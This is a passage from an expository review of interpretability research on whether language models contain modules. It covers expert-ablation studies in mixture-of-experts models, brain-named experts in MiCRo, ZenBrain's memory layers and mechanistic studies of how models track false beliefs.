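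At least one of the failures came close to matching the one success. In the last layer of one Qwen model, the variability of an expert's activity had an effect of about 0.22, almost as large as the successful result, but it failed the second significance test. With 200 positions per test, the study can't rule out weak relationships, but it does show that none of these statistics reliably predicts which of the active experts a token depends on.

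A further experiment suggests why. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts from one layer of OLMoE at a time. In the early and middle layers they tested, this raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average, which leaves the correct token with about 92% of its former probability. When almost any expert can be removed with little effect, no ranking can do much better than another. The effect was larger in the last layer, where removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155 nats and removing seven raised it by 0.431.

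These tests compared experts that were active on the same token and removed them at one position at a time. They don't show how well the model would do a whole task if it lost every expert it favours for that task.

### Six families of experts in Command A+

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, ran that experiment on Command A+, an open model from the company Cohere with 218 billion weights, of which about 25 billion are active on any token. Each layer has 128 experts and uses eight, plus one that is always on. The study had five steps:

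1. Record which experts the model uses on labelled texts.
2. For each of six categories (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning), choose the 16 experts whose use rises most on that category. These form a family.
3. Write down the families and the hypotheses before removing anything.
4. Mask one family at a time, so that the router has to pick other experts.
5. Measure the rise in loss on the family's own category and on the others, and compare the first with the effect of masking 16 random experts.

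To count as a module, a family had to pass two tests. First, removing it had to damage its own category by more than two standard deviations above the average damage from removing random experts. Second, the worst damage to another category could be no more than a third of the damage to its own. This second test, the selectivity rule, puts a number on the idea that a module can be removed "largely without affecting the rest", although the one-third cutoff is arbitrary.

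The researchers applied a simple and a strict version of the rule. The simple version uses the measured averages. The strict version resamples the test texts many times to allow for chance in their selection, and requires the family to pass even at the unfavourable ends of the resulting ranges. The table gives the results in nats, on Wikipedia articles for the languages and on the corresponding texts for the other categories.

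| Family | Damage to own category | Limit from random experts | Worst damage to another category | Simple version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass, by 0.002 | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail, by 0.009 | Fail |
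| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | Not given | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic family passed both versions. A rise of 1.80 nats means the correct token has about a sixth of its former probability. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, rose from 8.2 to 49 for Arabic. The result held when the team repeated the experiment on a version of the model with more precise weights.

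The other verdicts depended on how the researchers measured the damage. Spanish looked like a module on one collection of texts, but on Wikipedia the damage spread to Arabic. The mathematics family passed the simple version when the researchers measured the probability of the correct solution. But masking it lowered the share of problems solved by 16 percentage points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, so the damage was far from selective. Masking the code family made the model much worse at predicting the text of programming problems but had no measurable effect on how many it solved.

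Some of these changes may be noise. The mathematics test had only 25 problems, so a 16-point loss is four problems, and the programming test had 60. The random comparison used about ten draws. The finding of one module in six also depends on the strict version of the rule. The preregistered version gives three in six, although two families are so close to the threshold that a tiny change in the data could make it two or four.

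The Arabic result also has limits. The published test compares each language family only with another language, so it doesn't show whether removing the Arabic family harms mathematics or code. Removing it also raises the loss in English by 0.43 nats, which increases perplexity by about half. Some of that rise may come from removing any 16 experts, but the table gives the random comparison only for each family's own category.

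The way the researchers built the families may have hidden other modules. Each family seems to consist of 16 expert numbers, which the researchers masked in every layer. Since expert 30 in one layer is unrelated to expert 30 in another, such a family would mix experts that favour a category with experts that don't. Choosing experts separately in each layer might produce families with less of this mixing.

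This could also explain why masking a few experts did more damage in one model than masking many did in another. Salomone and colleagues masked up to 32 of the experts that Command A+ uses most widely across tasks, and accuracy on a hard version of MMLU fell by only about 11 points. Masking a committee of at most four experts in a single layer had crippled DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The models differ, but the experts were also chosen differently, since the committees were picked layer by layer at the token where the answer begins.

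The researchers suggest that Arabic stands out because a router can easily detect its distinct script and vocabulary, while mathematics, code and general reasoning share the same underlying computations. That may be part of the answer, but Chinese also has a distinctive script, and its family clearly failed. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say why Arabic is special.

### Two descriptions of one model

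As a check on their method, Salomone's team also recorded routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The lists of favoured experts for two languages had an average overlap of 0.60, while those for a language and a task had an average overlap of only 0.19. In Command A+, the corresponding figures were 0.49 and 0.40. Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore seems to separate language experts from task experts more clearly than Command A+ does, although it is also one of the three models in which the Standing Committee study found almost no specialization.

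Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, had reported an even sharper division. They counted an expert as specialized for one kind of text if the share of tokens it was active on was at least 30 percentage points higher there than in general English. In four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, no expert was specialized both for languages other than English and for mathematics or medicine.

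These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. The committee study compared school subjects, all in English. The others compared languages with tasks, which differ in almost every word. The position in the text where routing is measured also matters, because routing varies widely from token to token, depending on things such as the part of speech. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore averaged over all the tokens in a text.

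The third difference is how each study ranked the experts. Suppose expert A is active on 90% of tokens in every kind of text, while expert B is active on 5% of tokens in general text and 40% in mathematics. Expert A is near the top of every list of the busiest experts, so the lists look alike. Subtracting each expert's use in general text from its use in mathematics leaves A with 0 points and B with 35, so only B counts as specialized. A model can easily have both a shared core and specialists, and each method is designed to find one of them.

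The complete separation of language and task experts is less striking than it sounds. The mathematical and medical texts were in English, so an expert that was active only on other languages could not have counted as a task expert. The lists were also short. With the thresholds that the researchers used to improve performance on mathematics, they selected 22 task experts from the more than 3,500 experts in 28 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two short lists drawn from so many experts may well not overlap by chance.

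Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the missing interventions in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. They looked at the 15 most-used experts for each of ten languages in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40% of its use. Then they masked a language's exclusive experts in the first five layers, five middle layers or the last five, and gave the model mathematics problems in eight languages. The last two columns show how often the model replied in the language of the question.

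| Language | Accuracy, intact | Early layers masked | Middle layers masked | Late layers masked | Right language, intact | Right language, late layers masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% | 97.6% | 24.8% |
| German | 88.8% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 12.4% |
| French | 86.4% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 3.6% |
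| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

French gives the clearest result. With the experts exclusive to French masked in the last five layers, the model almost never replied consistently in French, but it solved slightly more of the math problems. Masking the late experts of other languages barely changed how often it replied in French. The French experts are therefore needed for writing in French but not for the mathematics, which is close to what we would expect of a module for French output. The same pattern appears in German.

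The early-layer results are harder to interpret. Masking the Swahili experts lowered the Swahili score by 48.0 points, and the largest drop in another language was 12.0 points, in Bengali, which would pass the one-third rule. Masking the Bengali experts lowered Bengali by 31.2 points but also lowered Swahili by 20.4, which would fail. Swahili also fell by 7.2 points when the researchers masked the English experts and by 6.0 when they masked the German ones. It was already the model's weakest language, so it may be more sensitive to damage than stronger languages are. Chen and colleagues compared each set only with other languages' experts. A comparison with the same number of random experts, equally active on Swahili text, would show how much of the loss is specific.

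In both multilingual studies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, different languages used more similar sets of experts in the middle layers than in the early or late layers, which fits the small effect of masking there. The pattern may depend on the model and its training. *Towards Democratizing LLMs* reports that when researchers trained OLMoE further on many languages, the early layers stayed general and language-specific experts developed in the later layers.

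### From a routing record to evidence

A routing record can show whether a model uses the same experts for two tasks or different ones, which a single score can't. It can also reveal differences between models that perform equally well. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, describe earlier work in which they trained small language models with five routing arrangements. The models sent tokens through their experts in quite different ways but predicted text about equally well. In the French experiment, the accuracy score even went up while the replies changed language, so it didn't reveal the damage.

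But a routing record only helps researchers choose which experts to remove. Whether the removal counts as evidence depends heavily on what they compare it with. In another experiment, Ternovtsii and Bilak built a small model with 1,024 tiny experts in each layer and suppressed one expert at a time. Suppressing an expert associated with words about time lowered the probability of such words by 34%, and suppressing one associated with places lowered the probability of place words by 23%. For numbers and connecting words such as "moreover", the effect was close to zero. Suppressing a random expert also had no effect.

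The comparison with a random expert is a weak control because the model uses at most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts on any token. A random expert would be idle about 99% of the time, and suppressing an idle expert can't change anything. The experiment therefore shows only that the time expert matters more than an idle one. To show that it matters because it deals with time, the researchers would need to suppress other experts that are just as active on the same sentences. Rewriting the place expert's output is better evidence of a specific role, since it roughly halved the probability of place words and left control sentences unchanged.

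Random sets of the same size are a better control in Command A+, where each token uses eight of 128 experts and any 16 are likely to include some active ones. But the Arabic family was chosen because it is used heavily on Arabic, so masking it disrupts more of the routing on Arabic text than masking a random set does. A fairer control would mask experts that are used just as heavily on Arabic but also heavily on other text. If that did as much damage to Arabic, heavy use would be enough to explain the family's effect, without any specialization in Arabic.

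Researchers should use one set of texts to choose which experts to remove and another to measure the damage, as Salomone's team did with Wikipedia. They should test every kind of task, with enough problems to detect a modest loss, and measure both the probability of the right answer and the share of problems solved. Removing the Arabic family of experts did damage on new texts, and much more damage than removing random experts. Researchers should next test whether Command A+ can still do mathematics and write code without that family.

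## Modules that are built in and named in advance

Some developers decide which parts a system will have and what to call them before training starts, whereas nobody planned the Arabic experts in Command A+. Designing a part in advance ensures that it exists, with its own weights or code, but doesn't show whether it does the work in its name or whether the system needs it for that work.

MiCRo (Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners) is a language model built to have brain-like modules. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, built several versions from small open models with 135 million to 3 billion weights, and presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They made four copies of each layer, including its attention and feed-forward steps, and added a router that sends each token to one of the copies. They named the copies after brain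 networks: Language after the language network, Logic after the multiple demand network, Social after the theory-of-mind network, and World after the default mode network, which is active when people remember or imagine things.

At this point the names mean nothing, because four copies of the same layer do the same thing. Training in three stages is supposed to make the names true:

1. *Train the experts.* The team collected 3,055 examples: 1,027 on mathematics, logic and physics, 1,028 on social matters such as irony and false beliefs, and 1,000 on knowledge of the world. Each has a step-by-step answer. GPT-4o labelled every phrase of every answer with one of the four experts, and each phrase trained only the expert in its label.
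2. *Train the router.* The team froze everything else and trained the router to choose experts on the same examples.
3. *Train everything together.* The whole model then learned from about 939,000 general examples without labels.

In the version the team followed through the third stage, based on Llama-3.2-1B, the routing hardly changed. The experts could have stopped matching their names or come to do the same work, because the labelled examples make up only about 0.3% of the total and nothing in this stage forces the experts to stick to their subjects.

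The same recipe usually failed when the four experts had separate feed-forward networks but shared the attention step, as in most mixture-of-experts models. Of the five models the team built this way, the one based on Llama-3.2-1B divided its work as intended, but the one based on the larger Llama-3.2-3B and another with 1.7 billion weights did not. Two smaller ones often sent tokens to the Language expert whatever the subject. All five had an expert called Social that was trained on the same social examples, so neither the name nor the training data guarantees that an expert specializes.

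### What the experts respond to

EPFL, the Swiss university where the team is based, illustrates the routing with a story about Emma, who wants to split a 60-franc dinner bill among three friends. She knows that one of them, Jake, has lost his job and is too proud to say he is struggling. According to AlKhamissi, the model sends the numbers to Logic and the words about the social situation to Social.

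The main routing test used question-and-answer pairs that GPT-5 wrote for each expert. Arithmetic went mostly to Logic and social questions mostly to Social, as intended. But the prompt for GPT-5 described the brain networks in the same words as the prompt GPT-4o used to label the training phrases. The test therefore shows that the router learned the labelling scheme, but not that the scheme identifies social reasoning. If the description led both models to treat any mention of feelings as social, the router would pass the test by detecting words about feelings.

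More independent evidence comes from 1,000 six-word sentences that people had already rated for an unrelated study. The more a sentence was about someone's mental state, the more likely the router was to select Social, and this correlation was stronger than for any other expert. Ratings for physical objects and places correlated with World. Ratings for grammar and plausibility correlated with Language, mainly in the early layers. This is good evidence that Social responds to talk about minds, though reading a six-word sentence requires little reasoning about them.

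The team also ran the three localizers from its earlier work on ordinary language models. For each contrast, it found the 10% of units in the whole model that responded most selectively and checked which experts they belonged to. In the paper's first version, the language localizer picked out the Language expert and the contrast between hard and easy sums picked out Logic, but the theory-of-mind localizer did not pick out Social. In the October 2025 version, the team still questions whether that localizer is robust enough, citing the study by Jamaa and colleagues in which it failed on 16 other models.

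That explanation is plausible, since the localizer missed an expert that other evidence links to social text. But an expert that responds to emotion and conversation in general might not distinguish stories about false beliefs from stories about outdated photographs. Then the localizer would be right not to select it, and the expert's name would be too specific. The localizer's success with the Logic expert is less informative than it looks, because the team had trained that expert on mathematics, so we would expect hard sums to engage it whether or not it resembles a brain network.

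### Removing an expert

Removing the Logic expert caused large drops on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and Minerva Math, while removing the Social expert slightly raised the scores. A routing record can't show this selective need for one expert. Results on the general benchmarks were more mixed, with some groups of questions in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard relying on one expert and others on several.

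The results for the Language expert don't fit the definition of a module. The conference poster by AlKhamissi and colleagues summarizes them as "Language ablation hurts everywhere". The early layers send most tokens to this expert whatever the subject, so removing it disrupts mathematics as well as grammar. The team compares this to the brain, where the language network handles almost all verbal input before other networks take over. But people who lose that network can still do arithmetic with digits. The published results don't rule out that "early processing" might be a more accurate name for an expert that every task needs.

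The main gap in the evidence for Social is the lack of a dedicated test of social reasoning. A double dissociation between Logic and Social requires a social task on which the model does worse without Social but not without Logic. The removal experiments used only two mathematics tests and two broad collections of benchmarks. The team does give examples in which the model without Social answers a personal question coherently but without empathy. These examples suggest that Social affects the tone of an answer. To show that the model needs Social to work out what people think, the team could remove it and give the model the false-belief questions used in earlier studies.

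### Does it matter what the experts are trained to do?

Even if each expert does its named job, four experts trained on any four different sets of examples might perform just as well. A random-assignment control would test this most cleanly. The experimenter keeps the architecture, the examples and the three training stages the same but shuffles the labels, so that a phrase about irony might train Logic and a step in a sum might train World. If the shuffled model scores as well as the original, the benefit comes from having several experts or from training in stages, rather than from dividing the work along the lines of the brain.

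The main control in the October 2025 version of the paper is close to this. It has the same four-expert architecture and the same total amount of training data, but it has no labels, and the team mixed the 3,055 examples (used twice) with the general ones instead of training in separate stages. A difference between this model and MiCRo could therefore come from the labels or from the order of training. The team also trained an ordinary model with no experts on the same mixture. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, calculated from the scores in that version.

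| Original model | No experts | Four experts without labels | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 31.6% | 31.7% | 30.7% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 38.5% | 39.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.5% | 38.8% | 40.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.4% | 51.1% | 52.2% |

MiCRo did better than the unlabelled experts by a little over 1 point in the two larger models and slightly worse in the two smaller ones. About half of its lead in the larger models came from GSM8K, where it was ahead by 4.2 and 5.6 points. The ordinary model beat MiCRo in three of the four rows. After a further round of training on human preferences, however, MiCRo was ahead on four reasoning benchmarks, with an average of 26.8% against 25.4% for Llama-3.2-1B. The abstract of the conference version, by AlKhamissi and colleagues, describes MiCRo as matching or outperforming comparable baselines, though "roughly matching" is a fairer summary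 of the table.

The paper also reports higher scores after removing the least useful expert. For MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the team tried removing each expert in turn and removing none, then reported the best score for each group of questions. With four experts, that means picking the highest of five scores, which would raise the result somewhat even if the removals had only random effects. The team treated the unlabelled control the same way, so the comparison with that control is more reliable than the size of the gain.

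On CogBench, a set of seven classic psychology experiments adapted for language models, the larger MiCRo models behaved more like people than either control did, and the smaller ones were about as close to people as the controls. This supports the design, but as with Centaur, behaving like people doesn't show what the model's parts do.

The benchmark scores also barely reflect whether the experts specialize. Of the versions based on SmolLM2-360M, the one with separate attention routed each subject to the intended expert and averaged 38.7%, while the one with shared attention often used the Language expert instead and averaged 38.6%.

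### A loss that imposes the division

MiCRo's developers used labels to guide the router only at the start of training. A more forceful approach is to penalize the router throughout training whenever it departs from the labels. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach in a setting simple enough for mathematical proof.

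In their setting, a task is a set of facts together with some sentence patterns for stating them. One task might contain "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Spain", and another "Hindi is spoken widely in India". They proved that a transformer with a single layer can give every task its own expert. One attention head encodes the pattern and another encodes the subject, such as "Paris". The router looks only at the pattern and picks the expert, which then looks up the subject. If a task has $P$ patterns of at most $L$ words and fewer than $N$ facts, its expert needs at most

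$$L \times P + N$$

neurons. With five patterns of up to ten words and a limit of 200 facts, that is 250 neurons, however many other tasks the model has learned.

The theorem shows that a neatly divided network exists, but not that training would find it. To see what training does, Nandakumar and colleagues built small one-layer models with up to nine experts and trained them on 10 to 40 tasks, using facts from the database Wikidata. Some models learned only to predict the next word. Others had the usual penalty for uneven use of experts. A third group had a task-routing loss:

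$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} \ln p_{x,e_x}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in a batch, $e_x$ is the expert the researchers assigned to token $x$'s task, and $p_{x,e_x}$ is the probability the router gives that expert. A token adds 0.11 to the sum if the probability is 0.9, and 1.61 if it is 0.2. The training procedure multiplied this loss by 0.2 and added it to the loss for predicting words.

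Routing maps for models with 20 tasks and seven experts show that models trained with the routing loss sent each task mostly to one expert, while those trained without it spread each task over several. Accuracy was 89.6% with word prediction alone, 90.1% with the penalty for uneven use, and 91.2% with the routing loss.

So dividing the work cleanly among experts changed the score very little. The routing loss gave the best result in 14 of the 16 settings with more than one expert and beat word prediction alone by an average of 1.1 points, so it may have a small real benefit. But you can't infer a model's routing from its score. On ten tasks, a model with a single expert, which can't divide its work among experts, scored 88.8%, while a model with seven experts and the routing loss scored 88.7%.

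A score can therefore fail to reflect modularity, so developers can't treat a good score as evidence that the named parts work as named, or a lack of improvement as evidence that they don't.

Clean routing isn't enough to show that each expert is a distinct module either. With 20 tasks and seven experts, each expert must handle about three tasks on average, and the researchers decided which tasks would share an expert. The experiment also didn't remove any experts. The single-expert model did almost as well as the others, so the embeddings and attention, which all tasks share, may account for much of the performance.

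### ZenBrain's seven memory layers

Developers also build named modules around a language model, as separate software. ZenBrain is a memory system for AI agents, which need to keep track of facts from one conversation to the next. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes seven layers of memory: working, short-term, episodic, semantic, procedural, core and cross-context. Most of the names come from psychology, where episodic memory is memory of particular events and semantic memory is general knowledge.

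The obvious control is a flat store, which keeps all the facts in one place. Both systems find relevant facts using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The paper originally reported, in April 2026, that the layered system was clearly better. In October, Bering published a corrected version explaining that this result came from a run that used a stand-in for the embedding model. The flat store scored 17.8% lower than the full system in that run, but 2.4% higher with a real embedding model from OpenAI.

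The table shows the results with the real model. F1 measures how well the words in the retrieved text match those in the correct answer. The last column gives the share of questions where the retrieved text contained at least half of the answer's first five longer words.

| System | F1 | Change in F1 | Questions with enough answer words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.0581 | | 45.8% |
| Without working memory | 0.0581 | 0.0% | 45.8% |
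| Without episodic memory | 0.0555 | −4.5% | 46.8% |
| Without semantic memory | 0.0577 | −0.7% | 49.3% |
| Without procedural memory | 0.0587 | +1.0% | 46.6% |
| Without core memory | 0.0587 | +1.0% | 48.2% |
| Flat store | 0.0595 | +2.4% | 50.4% |

Episodic memory is the only layer with a noticeable benefit, and only on one measure. On the other measure, removing any of the last four layers improved the result, and the flat store did best. The other two layers, short-term and cross-context, are not in the table because the tested code contained them only as names. "Removing" them changed nothing, which could easily be misread as evidence that the system doesn't need them.

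These results cover one benchmark and one real embedding model, and they test only whether sorting facts into layers helps to find them. Bering suggests that the layers may still be useful for deciding what to forget and what to strengthen. But on this evidence, the psychological names describe how the software is organized, and sorting facts into these layers does not improve recall.

A second set of ablations in the same paper shows that a component can matter even if removing it has no effect in one test. Bering simulated a memory with 15 components, including a "MetacognitiveMonitor", and removed them one at a time. Under a moderate load, removing any one of 14 components made almost no difference. With faster forgetting, more facts and a longer period, nine removals lowered the quality of recall. Five of those nine had no effect under the moderate load but now caused a loss of more than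 89%. Bering calls this cooperative masking. While the load is light, the remaining components make up for the missing one, so each looks unnecessary.

Other components had no effect because they could never change which facts the system retrieves, under any load. The MetacognitiveMonitor, for example, multiplied every fact's relevance score by 1.02, which left the ranking unchanged. As Bering acknowledges, the simulation used simple stand-ins for the real components, so it doesn't show which ones ZenBrain itself needs. But it does show that when removing a component has no effect, this can mean that other components compensate, that the component does nothing, or that it was never in the tested system.

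### Routers between whole models

Some products have a router that chooses between complete models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it described a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower model for harder problems, and a router that picks between them based on factors such as the type and difficulty of the request. The slower model is a complete model, though people might be tempted to call it a "reasoning module".

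The two models are certainly separate parts, but each is a general language model that can write, calculate and answer questions about people, and the router is there largely to save time and computation. Sending difficult questions to one model doesn't make it a specialist in a particular subject. If OpenAI switched off the slower model, we would expect worse answers to hard questions in every subject, not the loss of one ability. The router's presence is also no evidence of how either model works inside. The case for modules would be much stronger if a router chose between a model that can only do mathematics and one that can't do any, but that case would rest on what each model can do without the other.

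### Tests for a named component

A developer who says that a system has a "social module" could support the claim with six tests. The same tests would work for a planner or an episodic memory.

1. *Is it in the system that was tested?* The component has to be present in the code that produced the results, and it has to be able to change the output.
2. *Does material from an independent source engage it?* Whoever writes or selects the test items should not use the descriptions or labels that trained the component.
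3. *Does its name predict better than rival names?* "Jake gives Emma three of his eight apples" is about people but requires only subtraction. A false-belief problem written in dry, formal language requires reasoning about a mind but has no emotional words. If the component responds to the apples and ignores the false belief, "text about people" is a better name than "social reasoning".
4. *Is the need for it selective?* Removing it should do much more damage to social tasks than to others, and removing another component should do the reverse. The comparison should include components that are equally active on the social tasks. If the removal has no effect, the developer should repeat it with harder tasks or a heavier load before calling the component unnecessary.
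5. *Do the labels matter?* A system with the same parts, data and training stages but shuffled labels should lack the selective pattern. If the developer also claims that the named division improves performance, the shuffled system should score worse, and so should a simple system with no division.
6. *Does the result survive ordinary changes?* It should hold with a different base model or embedding model, and with more than one reasonable way of scoring the answers.

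## Whether finding a module shows understanding

A component could pass all six of these tests and still contain nothing but stored answers, if it stored enough of them. Whether a system has a distinct part for an ability and whether it understands are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations. Suppose that four chatbots all get full marks on a standard test of reasoning about other people's beliefs:

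- *A module without understanding.* One component holds a huge table of stories about people with mistaken beliefs, each with its answer, and another holds a table of sums. Removing either table ruins its own task and spares the other. The table of stories is a small version of Block's lookup machine, and it is useless for any story it doesn't contain.
- *A module with understanding.* One component records what each character has seen and updates the record as the story goes on. The chatbot can use the record for new stories, to predict what people will do, and to explain why a lie worked. Without this component, it can still do sums and write grammatically.
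- *Understanding without a module.* The chatbot keeps the same kind of record, but with machinery that it also uses for out-of-date maps, backup copies of files and board games. Any damage to its reasoning about beliefs harms these other abilities too.
- *Neither.* The chatbot has no special component and always names the place where the object was at the start of the story, which happens to be the right answer throughout this test.

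Removing parts would show which of these chatbots have modules. But it would give the same result for the table of stories as for the component that records what characters have seen, because each is needed only for questions about beliefs. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to try new kinds of stories or find out how the component arrives at its answers.

### False-belief tests

In the original false-belief test, from 1983, children had to point to the cupboard where Maxi would look for his chocolate. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right one, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did (recounted in Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026, *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*).

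The psychologist Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that language models could not have memorized them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). But in 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such tasks could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 failed to recognize that this changed the person's belief.

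Newer models have a related weakness. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models, including versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, on 192 variants of the test. In half of the variants, the main character sees someone move the object, so the character's belief is true. The last sentence said either that the character "thinks" the object is in a certain place or that the character "goes to get" it from there. The researchers took the place with the higher probability as the model's answer.

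Larger models did better when the character's belief was false but worse when it was true. The word "thinks" had the same effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest this comes from how people use the word. Someone who says "Alex thinks the book is on the shelf" often means that it isn't, because otherwise "knows" would be more natural. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to name a place where the object isn't, which is the right answer only if the character is mistaken.

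So a model can do well on false-belief questions partly because of one word. The researchers leave open whether the models have a real ability to reason about beliefs, and think the learned pattern may help or interfere with such an ability. Adults show a milder version of the same effect.

Other studies also found both progress and weaknesses. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to what characters know rose with model size across 41 open models. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that OLMo 2 usually learned to say where objects were before it learned to say where characters believed they were. The effect of "thinks" remained through the later stages of OLMo 2's training, although Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that training to follow instructions reduced it somewhat across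 their models.

Scores can also collapse on harder stories. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a 2025 test with varied stories in which characters come and go, talk and move objects. GPT-4o got 9% right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. The test's designers deliberately picked stories that were hard for models, so these scores don't estimate performance on typical ones. The strongest models of 2026 may well do much better, but a test of them would still need to cover true beliefs as well as false ones.

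### How a model keeps track of beliefs

Looking inside a model can show whether it represents a character's belief separately from reality. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read one piece of information from the model's activity. Van Duijn and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues did this in 2024 with two models of about 7 billion weights. Their probes could read what the main character believed and, separately, what was true. Changing the activity along the directions the probes had found also changed the models' answers, even on tasks the probes hadn't been trained on. A related study found that changes in wording that should make no difference shifted the representation of other people's beliefs, but not that of reality.

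These results show that the models contain and use information about beliefs, but not how they compute it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps of that computation. It uses short stories in which two characters each fill a container that nobody can see into. For example, Bob fills one with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The task is to name what one character believes a container holds, or to answer "unknown" if that character couldn't know.

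The researchers tested three models with 14 to 405 billion weights. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the process has four steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the model marks each character and container as the first or second in the story.
2. In layers 33 to 38, it attaches these marks to the drink that goes with them. Coffee, the second drink, now carries the marks of Carla and her container.
3. When a question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their marks to find the position of the matching drink. By layer 34, the last token of the prompt holds the information "second drink", but not yet "coffee".
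4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that position to fetch the word "coffee".

The best evidence comes from a replacement ablation. The researchers wrote another story in which Carla comes first and fills her container with tea, then copied the activity at the last token from this story into the run on the original one. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activity represented the drink itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 usually changed the answer to "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to both questions, but it is the first drink in the original story, so the copied activity must have represented something like "the first drink".

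Memorizing stories or picking words that often go together would not easily explain this result. But the experiments used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds, not how often. The basic task also requires little reasoning about minds, since matching Carla with her own drink would work just as well for "What did Carla pour?"

The task depends more on what characters can know when the story includes a sentence saying whether one character can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues took the model's activity at this sentence in a story where the character could see, and copied it into a story where the character couldn't. Doing this in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink. The model evidently uses the sentence to update what a character knows. But because each story had only two characters, the researchers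 could not determine exactly what information the model passes on from the sentence.

### The same mechanism for photographs and code

None of this shows that the model has a module for reasoning about minds, and searches for such a module have produced conflicting results. Jamaa and colleagues tested a social localizer that failed to find one. Han and colleagues found neurons that mattered somewhat more for social tasks than for others. MiCRo's Social expert responds to language about minds but may not be needed for reasoning about them.

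Sahin and colleagues asked whether the mechanism behind success on false-belief stories has anything to do with minds in particular. They compared three tasks:

- *Belief.* Alice sees where something is and then either misses or watches its move to another place.
- *Photograph.* A photograph shows where something was, and may or may not be out of date.
- *Code.* In the programming language Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, which keeps its old values if `a` changes. With `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

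All three ask whether one thing still matches another that may have changed, but only one of them involves a mind.

Sahin and colleagues mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models that Prakash and colleagues had studied. They replaced the output of each of its 1,920 attention heads in turn and measured how much the preferred answer changed. One group of heads, mainly in layers 29 to 35, signalled whether there was a mismatch, and another, mainly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer.

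Mostly the same heads detected mismatches in every task. Their effects in the belief task had a correlation of 0.76 with their effects in the photograph task and 0.87 with those in the code task. Within the belief task, the correlation between heads' effects on detecting a mismatch and on fetching the answer was only 0.21, so high correlations are not automatic.

The researchers then tried steering 22 of the heads that detect mismatches in belief stories. For each head, they calculated the typical difference in output between prompts with and without a mismatch, and added it to the head's output while the model answered questions about beliefs. This moved the model towards the other answer by 20.9 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) when the difference came from belief stories, 23.2 when it came from photographs, and 15.6 when it came from code. Adding the differences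 to the wrong heads had almost no effect. The transfer was weaker in other cases, such as on code, where the difference from belief stories had only 36% of the effect of the one from code, so the tasks share a mechanism but don't use it in exactly the same way.

These results are evidence against one kind of mimicry, because if the model had only memorized stories about people who miss something, the heads it used for them would not help with Python. The results are also evidence against calling these heads a social module. If the model's success carried over to many other kinds of story, the model would be a good real example of understanding without a module. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has some computations that are specific to beliefs.

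A shared mechanism might also explain why the social localizer failed. The localizer contrasts false beliefs with outdated photographs, so units that do the same job for both would score near zero. Han and colleagues' results are also compatible with a shared mechanism, because they studied neurons in the feed-forward layers, not attention heads. A model could detect mismatches with shared heads and still have separate neurons for emotions and motives.

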